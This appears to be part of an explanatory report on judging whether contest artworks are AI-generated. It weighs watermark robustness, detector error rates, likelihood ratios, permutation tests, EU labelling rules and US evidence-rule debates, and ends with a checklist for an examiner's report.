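A company would probably reuse one key, which the guarantee doesn't cover. A fixed key always favours the same codes, which shifts the distribution slightly. Yossef and colleagues measured this shift with FID on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked images. FID was 4.64 between two unmarked groups and 4.75 to 5.22 between marked and unmarked ones. Someone with enough images might detect the shift, but 30 entries would almost certainly be too few.

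Other watermarks change the output more. With one key, Gaussian Shading reduced the variety of images from the same prompt by 9%, and SEAL reduced it by 13%. Less variety tends to raise MMD², so these watermarks could make a generator's images score as further from human work in a test that compares sets of images. *IConMark* (2025) describes a watermark that adds visible concepts to the scene, which also changes the distribution of images.

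CLIP would be a poor choice of embedding for this method. Its average similarity was 0.959 between versions of a picture saved at different JPEG qualities, and 0.863 between separate Stable Diffusion 2.1 images from one prompt. This small gap makes it hard to tell a damaged copy from a different picture. Yossef and colleagues trained their own encoder from DINOv2, and its averages were 0.985 and 0.222.

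### Detection after compression, noise and cropping

Choosing among candidates gives weak evidence about a single image. If 1% of unmarked images pass the check, the chance that at least one of 32 candidates passes can't exceed 32%, so the method can't detect more than 32% of marked images at that false positive rate. In testing, it detected 13.5%. When the scores of several images were averaged, the check detected 97.3% of sets of five and 99.7% of sets of ten at the same false positive rate.

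The table shows the percentage of initially detected single images that the checker still detected after damage. The threshold was set to flag 20% of unmarked images, so a value near 20% means the mark is effectively gone. Noise is given in grey levels.

| Change | 8 candidates | 16 candidates | 32 candidates | Tree-Ring | Gaussian Shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.2 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 100 | 100 |
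| JPEG, quality 75 | 95.4 | 97.2 | 96.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Noise, standard deviation 2 | 97.3 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Noise, standard deviation 6 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 90.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Centre crop, 75% | 67.1 | 57.7 | 52.0 | 54.5 | 32.5 |
| Centre crop, 50% | 49.1 | 36.7 | 30.7 | 18.5 | 20.5 |

The stronger noise is about the level at which Optic missed nearly half of Ha and colleagues' AI images. All the watermarks held up well against it and against moderate compression, but cropping damaged them far more.

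The same pattern holds for sets of images. With ten images per set, 32 candidates and a nominal false positive rate of 1%, detection fell from 100% on undamaged images to an average of 93.3% after compression, noise, blur and changes in brightness or contrast. After cropping or shifting, it fell to 33.9%.

This kind of mark suits the judge's portfolio if every entry came from the same marked generator, but it shares the set test's weakness if only a few did. Three marked images among 30 would raise the average score by about 0.047, less than its normal chance variation of 0.053.

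### ImageDetectBench

Guo and colleagues built ImageDetectBench to compare detectors that look for traces of generation with ones that look for a watermark. It pairs real images from four collections with AI images made from their captions, using a different generator for each collection. Each test set contains 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images.

The study tested five detectors that don't rely on watermarks and four watermark methods: Tree-Ring, Stable Signature, StegaStamp and a smoothed version of StegaStamp. StegaStamp hides 32 bits in a finished image. The smoothed version adds random noise to 100 copies of the image, reads the bits from each copy and uses the median number of bit errors.

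Three of the five ordinary detectors were tested on all eight common perturbations: JPEG and HEIF compression, Gaussian and Rayleigh noise, Gaussian and elastic blur, and changes in brightness and contrast. The other two, Hive and Illuminarty, are commercial services that limit free use, so they were tested only on Gaussian noise, with 200 images.

| Test | Best ordinary detector | Smoothed StegaStamp | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature |
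|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged, Stable Diffusion images | 94% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| JPEG, quality 40 | 88% | 100% | – | – |
| JPEG, quality 20 | – | 99% | 88% | 72% |

The table gives accuracy, and its first column covers only the three research detectors. Under the common perturbations, the watermark checkers almost never flagged a real image, so nearly all their errors were missed watermarks. Stable Signature's 72% at quality 20 therefore means it missed about 56% of marked images. Training had not included HEIF compression, Rayleigh noise or elastic blur. Under these, watermark checkers averaged about 95% accuracy and ordinary detectors about 85%, as long as the images still looked fairly similar to the originals.

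In the commercial test, extremely heavy noise (a standard deviation of 0.2, or a PSNR of about 14 dB) raised Hive's miss rate from 0% to 23% and Illuminarty's from 20% to 86%. Both versions of StegaStamp still made no errors.

Guo and colleagues recommend watermark checkers over ordinary detectors wherever both can be used. The evidence supports this, but the benchmark tested the checkers only on AI images that carried the right mark. Suppose 40% of the generated pictures entered in a contest carry a mark that the judge can check, and the checker finds 95% of those marks. It would catch 38% of the generated pictures. An ordinary detector that catches 55% would find more, but with more false alarms, so the judge should use both.

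### Marks that fail when the content changes

Nakra and Wu (2026), in *Understanding Semantic Perturbations on In-Processing Generative Image Watermarks*, tested how editing a watermarked image affects detection of the mark. They used a diffusion model to repaint the largest object in each picture, either changing its texture or replacing it with another object of the same kind or something entirely different. They also restyled whole images, for example making a photographic scene look like an oil painting. The table gives the percentage of marks detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

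| Edit | Stable Signature | Tree-Ring | Gaussian Shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texture on one object | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| Another object of the same kind | 1% | 98% | 100% |
| A different kind of object | 3% | 98% | 100% |
| New style for the whole image | 44% | 67% | 99% |

Stable Signature had withstood several kinds of ordinary processing, but after local edits, even small ones, its reader recovered about half the bits, no better than guessing. If the change in content caused the failure, most of the picture should have kept its mark after a small edit. Many repainting programs pass the whole image through their own encoder and decoder, which could erase the original decoder's mark from the whole image. Nakra and Wu describe the area outside the edit as unchanged, so this explanation needs checking. A simple test would be to run the program without changing the content.

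The results also depend on the editing tool. Yossef and colleagues edited 80 marked images with a different editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, and detected Gaussian Shading in only 37.5% of them, even with a threshold that flags about 20% of unmarked images. In other tests, they found that shifting a picture by 8 pixels almost eliminated Gaussian Shading's mark. An editor that slightly moves the whole picture could therefore destroy the mark, while one that keeps the picture aligned might not.

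Descriptions hidden in an image can help reveal such edits. Tondi and colleagues used AI to repaint 20% of the area of AI images and still recovered 96.9% of the hidden bits. If the recovered text describes a woman with a baby and the picture shows something else, an examiner can see that someone changed the picture.

### Content Seal, SynthID and C2PA

In July 2026, Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator that puts an invisible watermark called Content Seal in every picture. Meta said the watermark would survive cropping, compression, resizing and screenshots, according to Yildirim (2026) in *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds*. Meta also released a preview of a public checker.

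*Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images* (Vyas and Davis, 2026) describes a Reuters test of Meta's checker on 40 Muse Image pictures. The checker verified all 40 originals but failed to verify 55% of them after they were cropped to between a third and half of their original size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may remove the signal.

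The test used only 40 pictures, so the true failure rate for such crops could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. It didn't measure false alarms on human work or the effect of compression. It still shows that the judge should check the earliest available files for marks before cropping them to match.

Cao and colleagues class Google's SynthID as a watermark added during generation, while *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) lists it among methods that mark a finished picture. Either way, the mark is evidence that Google's tools were used, as long as Google controls who can add it. Google and OpenAI have warned that their detection tools can fail on altered images.

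The standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) attaches a signed record to the image file. The record can state which program made the image and how somebody edited it. Software can check the signature to see whether anyone has changed the record since it was signed. OpenAI supports the standard, and Meta uses it for labels.

The signature shows who vouched for the record, but it doesn't prove that the record is true or complete. The record is stored alongside the pixels, so a screenshot doesn't capture it, and many programs discard it when they save a new copy. An invisible watermark is embedded in the pixels. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* points out that a watermark can survive ordinary editing and contradict the metadata. If an entry carries a generator's watermark but its valid record doesn't mention AI,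 the judge should ask the entrant how the file was made.

### EU rules on marking AI images

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets transparency duties for companies that provide or use AI systems. Daws (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*, reported on 3 August 2026 that Article 50 had taken effect. Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, says that from 2 August companies must label content that looks authentic but isn't. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reports that a further duty, to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video by technical means, took effect on 2 December 2026.

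These rules should make marks more common, but they won't add marks to older images. Many pictures a judge sees in the next few years may predate the rules. People can also run downloadable models on their own computers, where no company controls whether the output carries a mark.

### What a found or missing mark tells the judge

A watermark found with a reliable checker is strong evidence that a particular company's system processed the picture, but it doesn't show how much of the picture the system made. An artist who paints a landscape by hand and then uses an AI tool to remove a speck of dust may end up with a watermarked file.

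Someone could also forge a mark to discredit an artist. Cao and colleagues warn that attackers could copy a valid mark from one image to another. In Guo and colleagues' tests, forgeries consistently failed when the attacker could only submit images to the watermark checker and see the results, but succeeded when the attacker had full access to the checker's internal workings. The judge should therefore compare a marked entry with the entrant's sketches and working files before disqualifying it.

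A missing mark is much weaker evidence than a detected one. The generator may not add one, the judge may not have the right checker, or cropping and editing may have removed it. Suppose 30% of generated pictures carry a mark the judge can check, and 80% of those marks survive the messaging app. The judge would then find a mark in 24% of generated pictures. If the judge initially thought there was a 20% chance that a picture was generated, finding no mark would lower this only to 16%. Finding a mark, using a checker with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, would raise it to 99.8%, leaving aside forgery and retouching.

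Checking all 30 entries doesn't help much if they would all have come from the same generator. There is a 70% chance that this generator adds no mark the judge can check, in which case all 30 results will be negative. If the judge initially put the chance that the whole portfolio was generated at 20%, 30 missing marks would lower it only to about 15%.

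## How much a passed stress test adds to a claim about origin

A passed stress test is evidence that damage doesn't affect a method's verdict only to the extent that the method would probably have failed if damage did affect it. If the method would have passed anyway, the pass is weak evidence. Finding no watermark is weak evidence about a picture's origin for a similar reason, since many generated pictures carry none that a checker can read.

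### Passes that could have been failures

Mukherjee and Chang compared each painting with copies of itself, so a pass at mild settings could mean either a small shift or none. These passes are still evidence against a large shift, because the same design flagged strong noise.

A positive control shows what a test can detect, but the change it introduces has to be about as small as the effect the examiner wants to rule out. A test that can detect when all the paintings have been swapped for photographs may still fail to detect the effect of compression.

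An examiner can build a control of roughly the right size by mixing AI imitations into a set of human works. Suppose the tolerance is an MMD² of 0.027 and the MMD² between fully generated and human works is 0.235. Replacing 34 of the 100 human works in one set with AI imitations then gives a true MMD² of 0.34² × 0.235, or about 0.027, provided the bandwidth is fixed.

Suppose the test flags this control in 90 of 100 runs and flags two untouched human sets in 1 of 100. The examiner then compares compressed human works with other, uncompressed ones, and the test passes. A pass has a 99% chance if compression does nothing and a 10% chance if it shifts the embeddings as much as the control did, so it is about ten times as likely in the first case. In the design that returns p = 1 whatever a mild alteration does, a pass is certain in both cases and therefore adds no evidence.

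### Three claims about origin

Even a convincing pass concerns the method and the files. Whether it helps to show who made the works depends on the claim.

| Claim | What the examiner needs | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| This image is AI-made | A watermark, or a detector with error rates measured on similar art with similar damage | Unusual human technique, file damage, retouching with an AI tool |
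| This portfolio came from a given generator | Images from that generator and its likely rivals, made from comparable prompts, and enough works to show a close match | A related model, or a generator nobody tried |
| This portfolio is not by the named artist | Documented works from the same period, with similar subjects and file histories | A change of style or subject, or another human painter |

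A claim that an image is AI-made also needs a definition of "AI-made". Ha and colleagues collected 40 hybrid pictures, which people had generated and then partly painted over. The error rates for purely human and purely generated images don't apply to these hybrids.

To link a portfolio to a generator, the examiner has to show similarity, which takes far more works than showing a difference. With 30 works per set, the smallest tolerance the judge could plausibly meet is an MMD² of about 0.15. That is more than half the distance between human and Stable Diffusion works, so a match with the generator would be very weak evidence of origin, and a watermark would be much better evidence.

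The set test most directly addresses the claim that a portfolio is not by the named artist. That claim doesn't involve AI, and work by a student or forger could produce the same rejection as work by a generator.

None of these set-level results applies to a single picture. Suppose a generator made 20 of the 30 entries and the entrant painted the other 10. The true MMD² would be (2/3)² × 0.235, or about 0.10, which the set test should detect easily. But anyone who then picked an entry at random and called it AI-generated would be wrong one time in three.

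Mukherjee and Chang accept that the set test can't show whether any one image was copied, and they used a separate audit to look for copies of individual works. For each of 2,500 images per generator, they found the most similar human work under three measures. They flagged an image if the match was closer than 99% of the nearest matches among human works in the same style. They expected about 25 flags per generator by chance. They got none for Stable Diffusion and seven for Latent Diffusion, and inspection showed that none of the seven was a copy. Five were Renaissance-style images that shared warm colours and soft textures with a religious scene by Correggio.

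### Likelihood ratios from Hive's error rates

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. For an "AI" verdict from a detector, it is

chance of the verdict if the image is AI-generated / chance of the verdict if a human made it

A ratio of 1 means the verdict is worthless. The table uses Ha and colleagues' rates for the commercial detector Hive. Hive produced no false positives on 280 clean human works, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3/280, or 1.07%, at 95% confidence, so the ratio can't be treated as infinite.

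| Verdict and files | Chance if AI-generated | Chance if human-made | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI", clean | 96.83% | At most about 1.07% | At least about 90 in favour of AI |
| "AI", strong Glaze | 67.56% | 3.23% | About 21 in favour of AI |
| "Human", clean | 3.17% | Close to 100% | About 32 in favour of human |
| "Human", strong Glaze | 32.44% | 96.77% | About 3 in favour of human |

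Glaze weakens both verdicts and makes the "human" verdict almost useless. A judge who applied the rates from clean files to a Glazed picture would overstate the strength of a "human" verdict roughly tenfold.

The figure of 90 is probably too high. Ha and colleagues describe testing 280 human works, but their percentages for clean files are consistent with about 210. For example, their combination of three detectors has a false positive rate of 0.48%, which is 1 error in 210, whereas 1 in 280 would be 0.36%. With 210 works, the upper bound on Hive's false positive rate rises to about 1.4%, and the lower bound on the ratio falls to 68.

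The works also came from only 53 artists. In the extreme case where Hive gave the same result for every picture by an artist, the effective sample size would be 53, and the ratio could be as low as about 18. The Glazed figure is uncertain too, because its false positive rate appears to come from nine errors in 279 works. Any ratio from about 11 to 46 is plausible.

An average ratio can also hide differences between generators. Hive missed 9% of the Adobe Firefly images it gave a definite verdict on, so the ratio for a "human" verdict is only about 11 if Firefly is the suspected generator.

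These rates leave out scores that Ha and colleagues classed as "not sure", which an examiner would still have to report. The published percentages suggest that this removed 14 of the 350 Glazed AI images and one of the 280 Glazed human works. If so, a "not sure" score favours AI by about 11 to 1, but that ratio is unreliable because it depends on a single human work.

### Turning a ratio into a probability

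A likelihood ratio isn't the probability that an image is AI-generated. To get that, the judge also needs a prior, which is the probability before seeing the verdict. The rule uses odds:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

Suppose Hive labels a Glazed entry "AI", with a likelihood ratio of 21. If the judge already thought there was a 20% chance that the entry was generated, the prior odds were 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 21 gives odds of 5.25, a probability of 84%. In a contest where only 2% of entries are generated, the same result gives a probability of 30%, so the picture is still more likely to be human work.

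An examiner usually lacks the information to choose the prior. The judge may know about the entrant's past work, sketches or an earlier complaint, none of which is available to the detector. The examiner should therefore report the likelihood ratio and show how the conclusion changes under different priors. The judge also has to avoid counting evidence twice. If an entry drew suspicion because of its glossy texture, and the detector responds to the same texture, the detector's verdict adds less evidence than the ratio suggests.

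Likelihood ratios from two tools can be multiplied only if the tools' errors are unrelated among works of the same origin. In that case, a detector with a ratio of 20 and a set test with a ratio of 3 give a combined ratio of 60. Two tools that both use CLIP probably have related errors.

### What the stress test adds to a rejection

Suppose the set test finds that the 30 entries differ from the documented paintings, and that it would find such a difference in 95% of fully generated portfolios. The ratio then depends on how often the test also flags honest portfolios. All figures in this example are invented.

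Before the stress test, the judge doesn't know how often the messaging app alone causes a rejection, and guesses 50%. The judge also thinks that 30% of honest entrants have changed subject or style enough to be rejected 95% of the time. An honest entrant's chance of rejection is therefore 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 63.5%. A dishonest entrant's chance is 95%, so a rejection is only about 1.5 times as likely for a dishonest entrant as for an honest one (0.95 / 0.635), which is very weak evidence.

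The judge now sends sets of documented paintings through the app, and the test flags 2% of them. The chance of rejecting an honest entrant falls to 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 30%. The ratio rises to 3.2, so the stress test has roughly doubled the strength of the evidence.

Further stress testing would barely raise the ratio. Even if the app never caused a rejection, the ratio would reach only 3.3, because changes of style and subject would still produce false alarms. Better reference works would help much more. If using paintings from the same period with similar subjects cut the share of honest entrants with a misleading change from 30% to 5%, the ratio would be about 14.

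A passed stress test can make a weak rejection usable, but it can't make up for a poor reference set. If a pass was certain from the start, it would not change the judge's 50% guess or the ratio of 1.5.

### Does a permutation test supply a known error rate?

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed factors for deciding whether to admit scientific evidence, including whether a method is testable and whether its error rate is known. Mukherjee and Chang argue that their method satisfies these criteria because permutation testing gives "exact Type I error control independent of the underlying data distribution", where a Type I error is a false positive.

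If both sets are independent samples from one source, the examiner can fix the false positive rate at 1% before starting. Someone who compares paintings by eye usually can't offer a similar guarantee. The guarantee holds for any embedding, which Mukherjee and Chang call critical for admissibility.

The permutation test's guarantee covers little because it holds for any embedding. If CLIP were replaced with a program that assigned every picture a random number, the test would still have a false positive rate of 1%, although its results would have nothing to do with art. An embedding that recorded only JPEG quality would be just as well calibrated. With it, the test would correctly detect a difference between files from a gallery and files from a messaging app, and a court could mistake that for a finding about the painter.

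The 1% covers chance differences between two samples. Other errors can be much more common:

- The reference set may be wrong. If the examiner compares an artist's recent portraits with early landscapes, the test may reject nearly every time, and by its own standard each rejection is correct.
- Someone may have selected the works. An examiner who tries 20 reference sets and reports only the one that gives a rejection has about an 18% chance of finding one by luck, if the comparisons are independent. A party who hand-picks pictures can do worse.
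- The files may not match. If the app causes a rejection in 40% of honest cases, the error rate that matters to the entrant is at least 40%.

The guarantee also doesn't cover missed differences, whose rate depends on the works and has to be measured.

Mukherjee and Chang misleadingly describe the significance level as the statistical analogue of the legal standard of proof. A standard of proof concerns how probable a claim is given all the evidence, whereas a significance level sets how often the test rejects when the sources are the same. US civil cases usually require a claim to be more likely than not. Translating that standard into a significance level of 0.5 would make the test flag half of all honest portfolios.

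Finding an error rate that a court could use would require running the whole procedure on cases with known answers. For example, an examiner could take 100 artists, assemble two documented sets of each artist's work from different galleries, send one set through a messaging app, and count the rejections. Zero rejections would put the false positive rate below about 3% at 95% confidence. Mukherjee and Chang's negative controls split single collections at random, so they don't include most of the errors this trial would reveal.

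They leave the choice of reference class to legal argument. That is reasonable in a copyright case, where the parties may argue about which works are relevant. But in a dispute about who made a portfolio, the choice of reference works can decide the result, so the examiner's error rate has to account for it.

### US rules on evidence from AI

In US federal courts, experts who use such tools fall under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side offering an expert must show that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment made explicit that each of these points must be shown to be more likely true than not. Before then, many courts had been admitting doubtful expert evidence and leaving the jury to consider its weaknesses.

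One example of AI evidence in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) is a program that compares two works of art for similarity. If an expert relies on the program, Rule 702 applies. It is less clear what applies when no expert testifies, such as when a gallery employee runs a picture through a detector and brings the printout to court.

The advisory committee drafted Rule 707 to close that gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to the output itself. After public comment, it narrowed the draft to cover artificial intelligence rather than all "machine-generated" evidence, and added a duty to notify the other side. The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced its result. In exceptional cases, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

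Three of the points that the draft's explanatory note says a court should usually consider bear directly on artwork: whether the training data represent the kind of case at hand, whether somebody has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side can examine it. A detector validated on clean photographs would do badly on the second point if the evidence were Glazed watercolours, and a stress test that used only random noise would do badly on it if the entries had been through a messaging app. If a commercial detector changes without notice, the other side would struggle to reproduce a result.

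Rule 707 is not in force. The committee recommended no action on it in May 2026 and planned more study. A symposium on whether the rule is needed is scheduled for October 2026, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* by Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that campaigns on court rules. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

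People disagree about whether the existing evidence rules leave a gap. *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Justice Department believed Rule 702 already covered AI-generated evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that courts already face AI evidence without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases.

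The law professor Jeffrey Bellin agrees that non-expert witnesses are the problem but proposes a different solution. He would treat an AI system's statements as hearsay, as if a witness were repeating what another person had said, according to the article abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The committee had considered the hearsay rule a poor fit because the usual remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

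This disagreement changes little for an examiner who testifies in person, because Rule 702 applies either way. A good stress test would count most toward the rule's requirement that methods be applied reliably to the case. A contest judge isn't bound by any of these rules but can ask the same questions.

### How disputes have treated claims of AI origin

The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), which it is holding in reserve. Under the draft, someone who challenges an item as AI-made would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was. The side offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. A detector verdict backed by error rates on similar pictures might meet the first requirement, although the draft sets no numerical threshold.

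The committee decided to wait partly because such disputes still seem rare. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had faced a deepfake challenge. The survey measures how often parties raised the issue, so it can't show how many fakes went unnoticed.

In a review of US cases for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Mitchell calls the results "staggeringly inconsistent". In *Huang v. Tesla*, Tesla refused to confirm that a video of Elon Musk was authentic and pointed out that he could be a target for deepfakes. The court criticised the refusal because every famous person could use the same excuse.

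Canadian courts have faced similar arguments. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises non-binding guidance for judges on the risks that people may present fakes as genuine or dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Under the guidance, judges should base their decisions on the rest of the evidence instead of speculation. It cites *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

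Those cases concern recordings, but the same reasoning applies to art. The existence of good image generators is no evidence that a particular painter used one, and the fact that detectors make mistakes doesn't show that a particular entry was made without AI.

Some disputes over AI art don't require a detector. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the applicant named an AI system as the author of a picture, and the courts refused copyright because the work had no human author. In 2023, the US Copyright Office reissued its registration for the comic *Zarya of the Dawn* to exclude the AI-generated images. The Office had learned about the use of Midjourney from the artist's social media posts.

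Contests are closer to the problem a judge faces. In the 2025 illustration contest run by the makers of the drawing program Clip Studio Paint, an AI-assisted prizewinner passed both visual inspection and detection tools but was later withdrawn. The organisers were right not to treat the earlier pass as final, because a detector's "human" verdict on an altered file can favour human origin by as little as 3 to 1. This single case doesn't show how often such reviews fail.

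### What an examiner's report should state

1. The exact claim: that an image is AI-made, that a portfolio came from a named generator, or that it is not by a named artist. The report should list the other explanations the examiner considered.
2. The history of every file, how the examiner obtained it, and each step used to match the sets. The examiner should keep untouched copies.
3. Who chose the reference works, by what rule, and how their dates and subjects compare with the disputed works. The report should include every reference set the examiner tried.
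4. The embedding, bandwidth, threshold, tolerance and number of works, with a note of which settings the examiner fixed before seeing results. Related works, such as studies from one series, need a separate count.
5. The measured distance and its uncertainty as well as the p-value.
6. How the examiner ran the stress test, how closely its damage resembled the damage in the real files, and how often the test caught a positive control of a stated size.
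7. The detector's version or the date of the check, its raw scores, and its false positives and misses on similar art. Counts are better than percentages, and "not sure" results belong in them.
8. A likelihood ratio with a plausible range, and the probability it gives under at least two priors.
9. Every watermark and C2PA check, including those that found nothing, and any sketches or working files that the entrant supplied.
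10. Results that disagree, along with enough data and code for the other side to repeat the work.
11. A conclusion no broader than the evidence. For example: "The 30 entries differ from 30 documented paintings of the same period by more than the messaging app can explain. In trials with known answers, this procedure flagged 2 of 100 honest portfolios and 93 of 100 generated ones. It cannot identify which of the entries, if any, a generator made."
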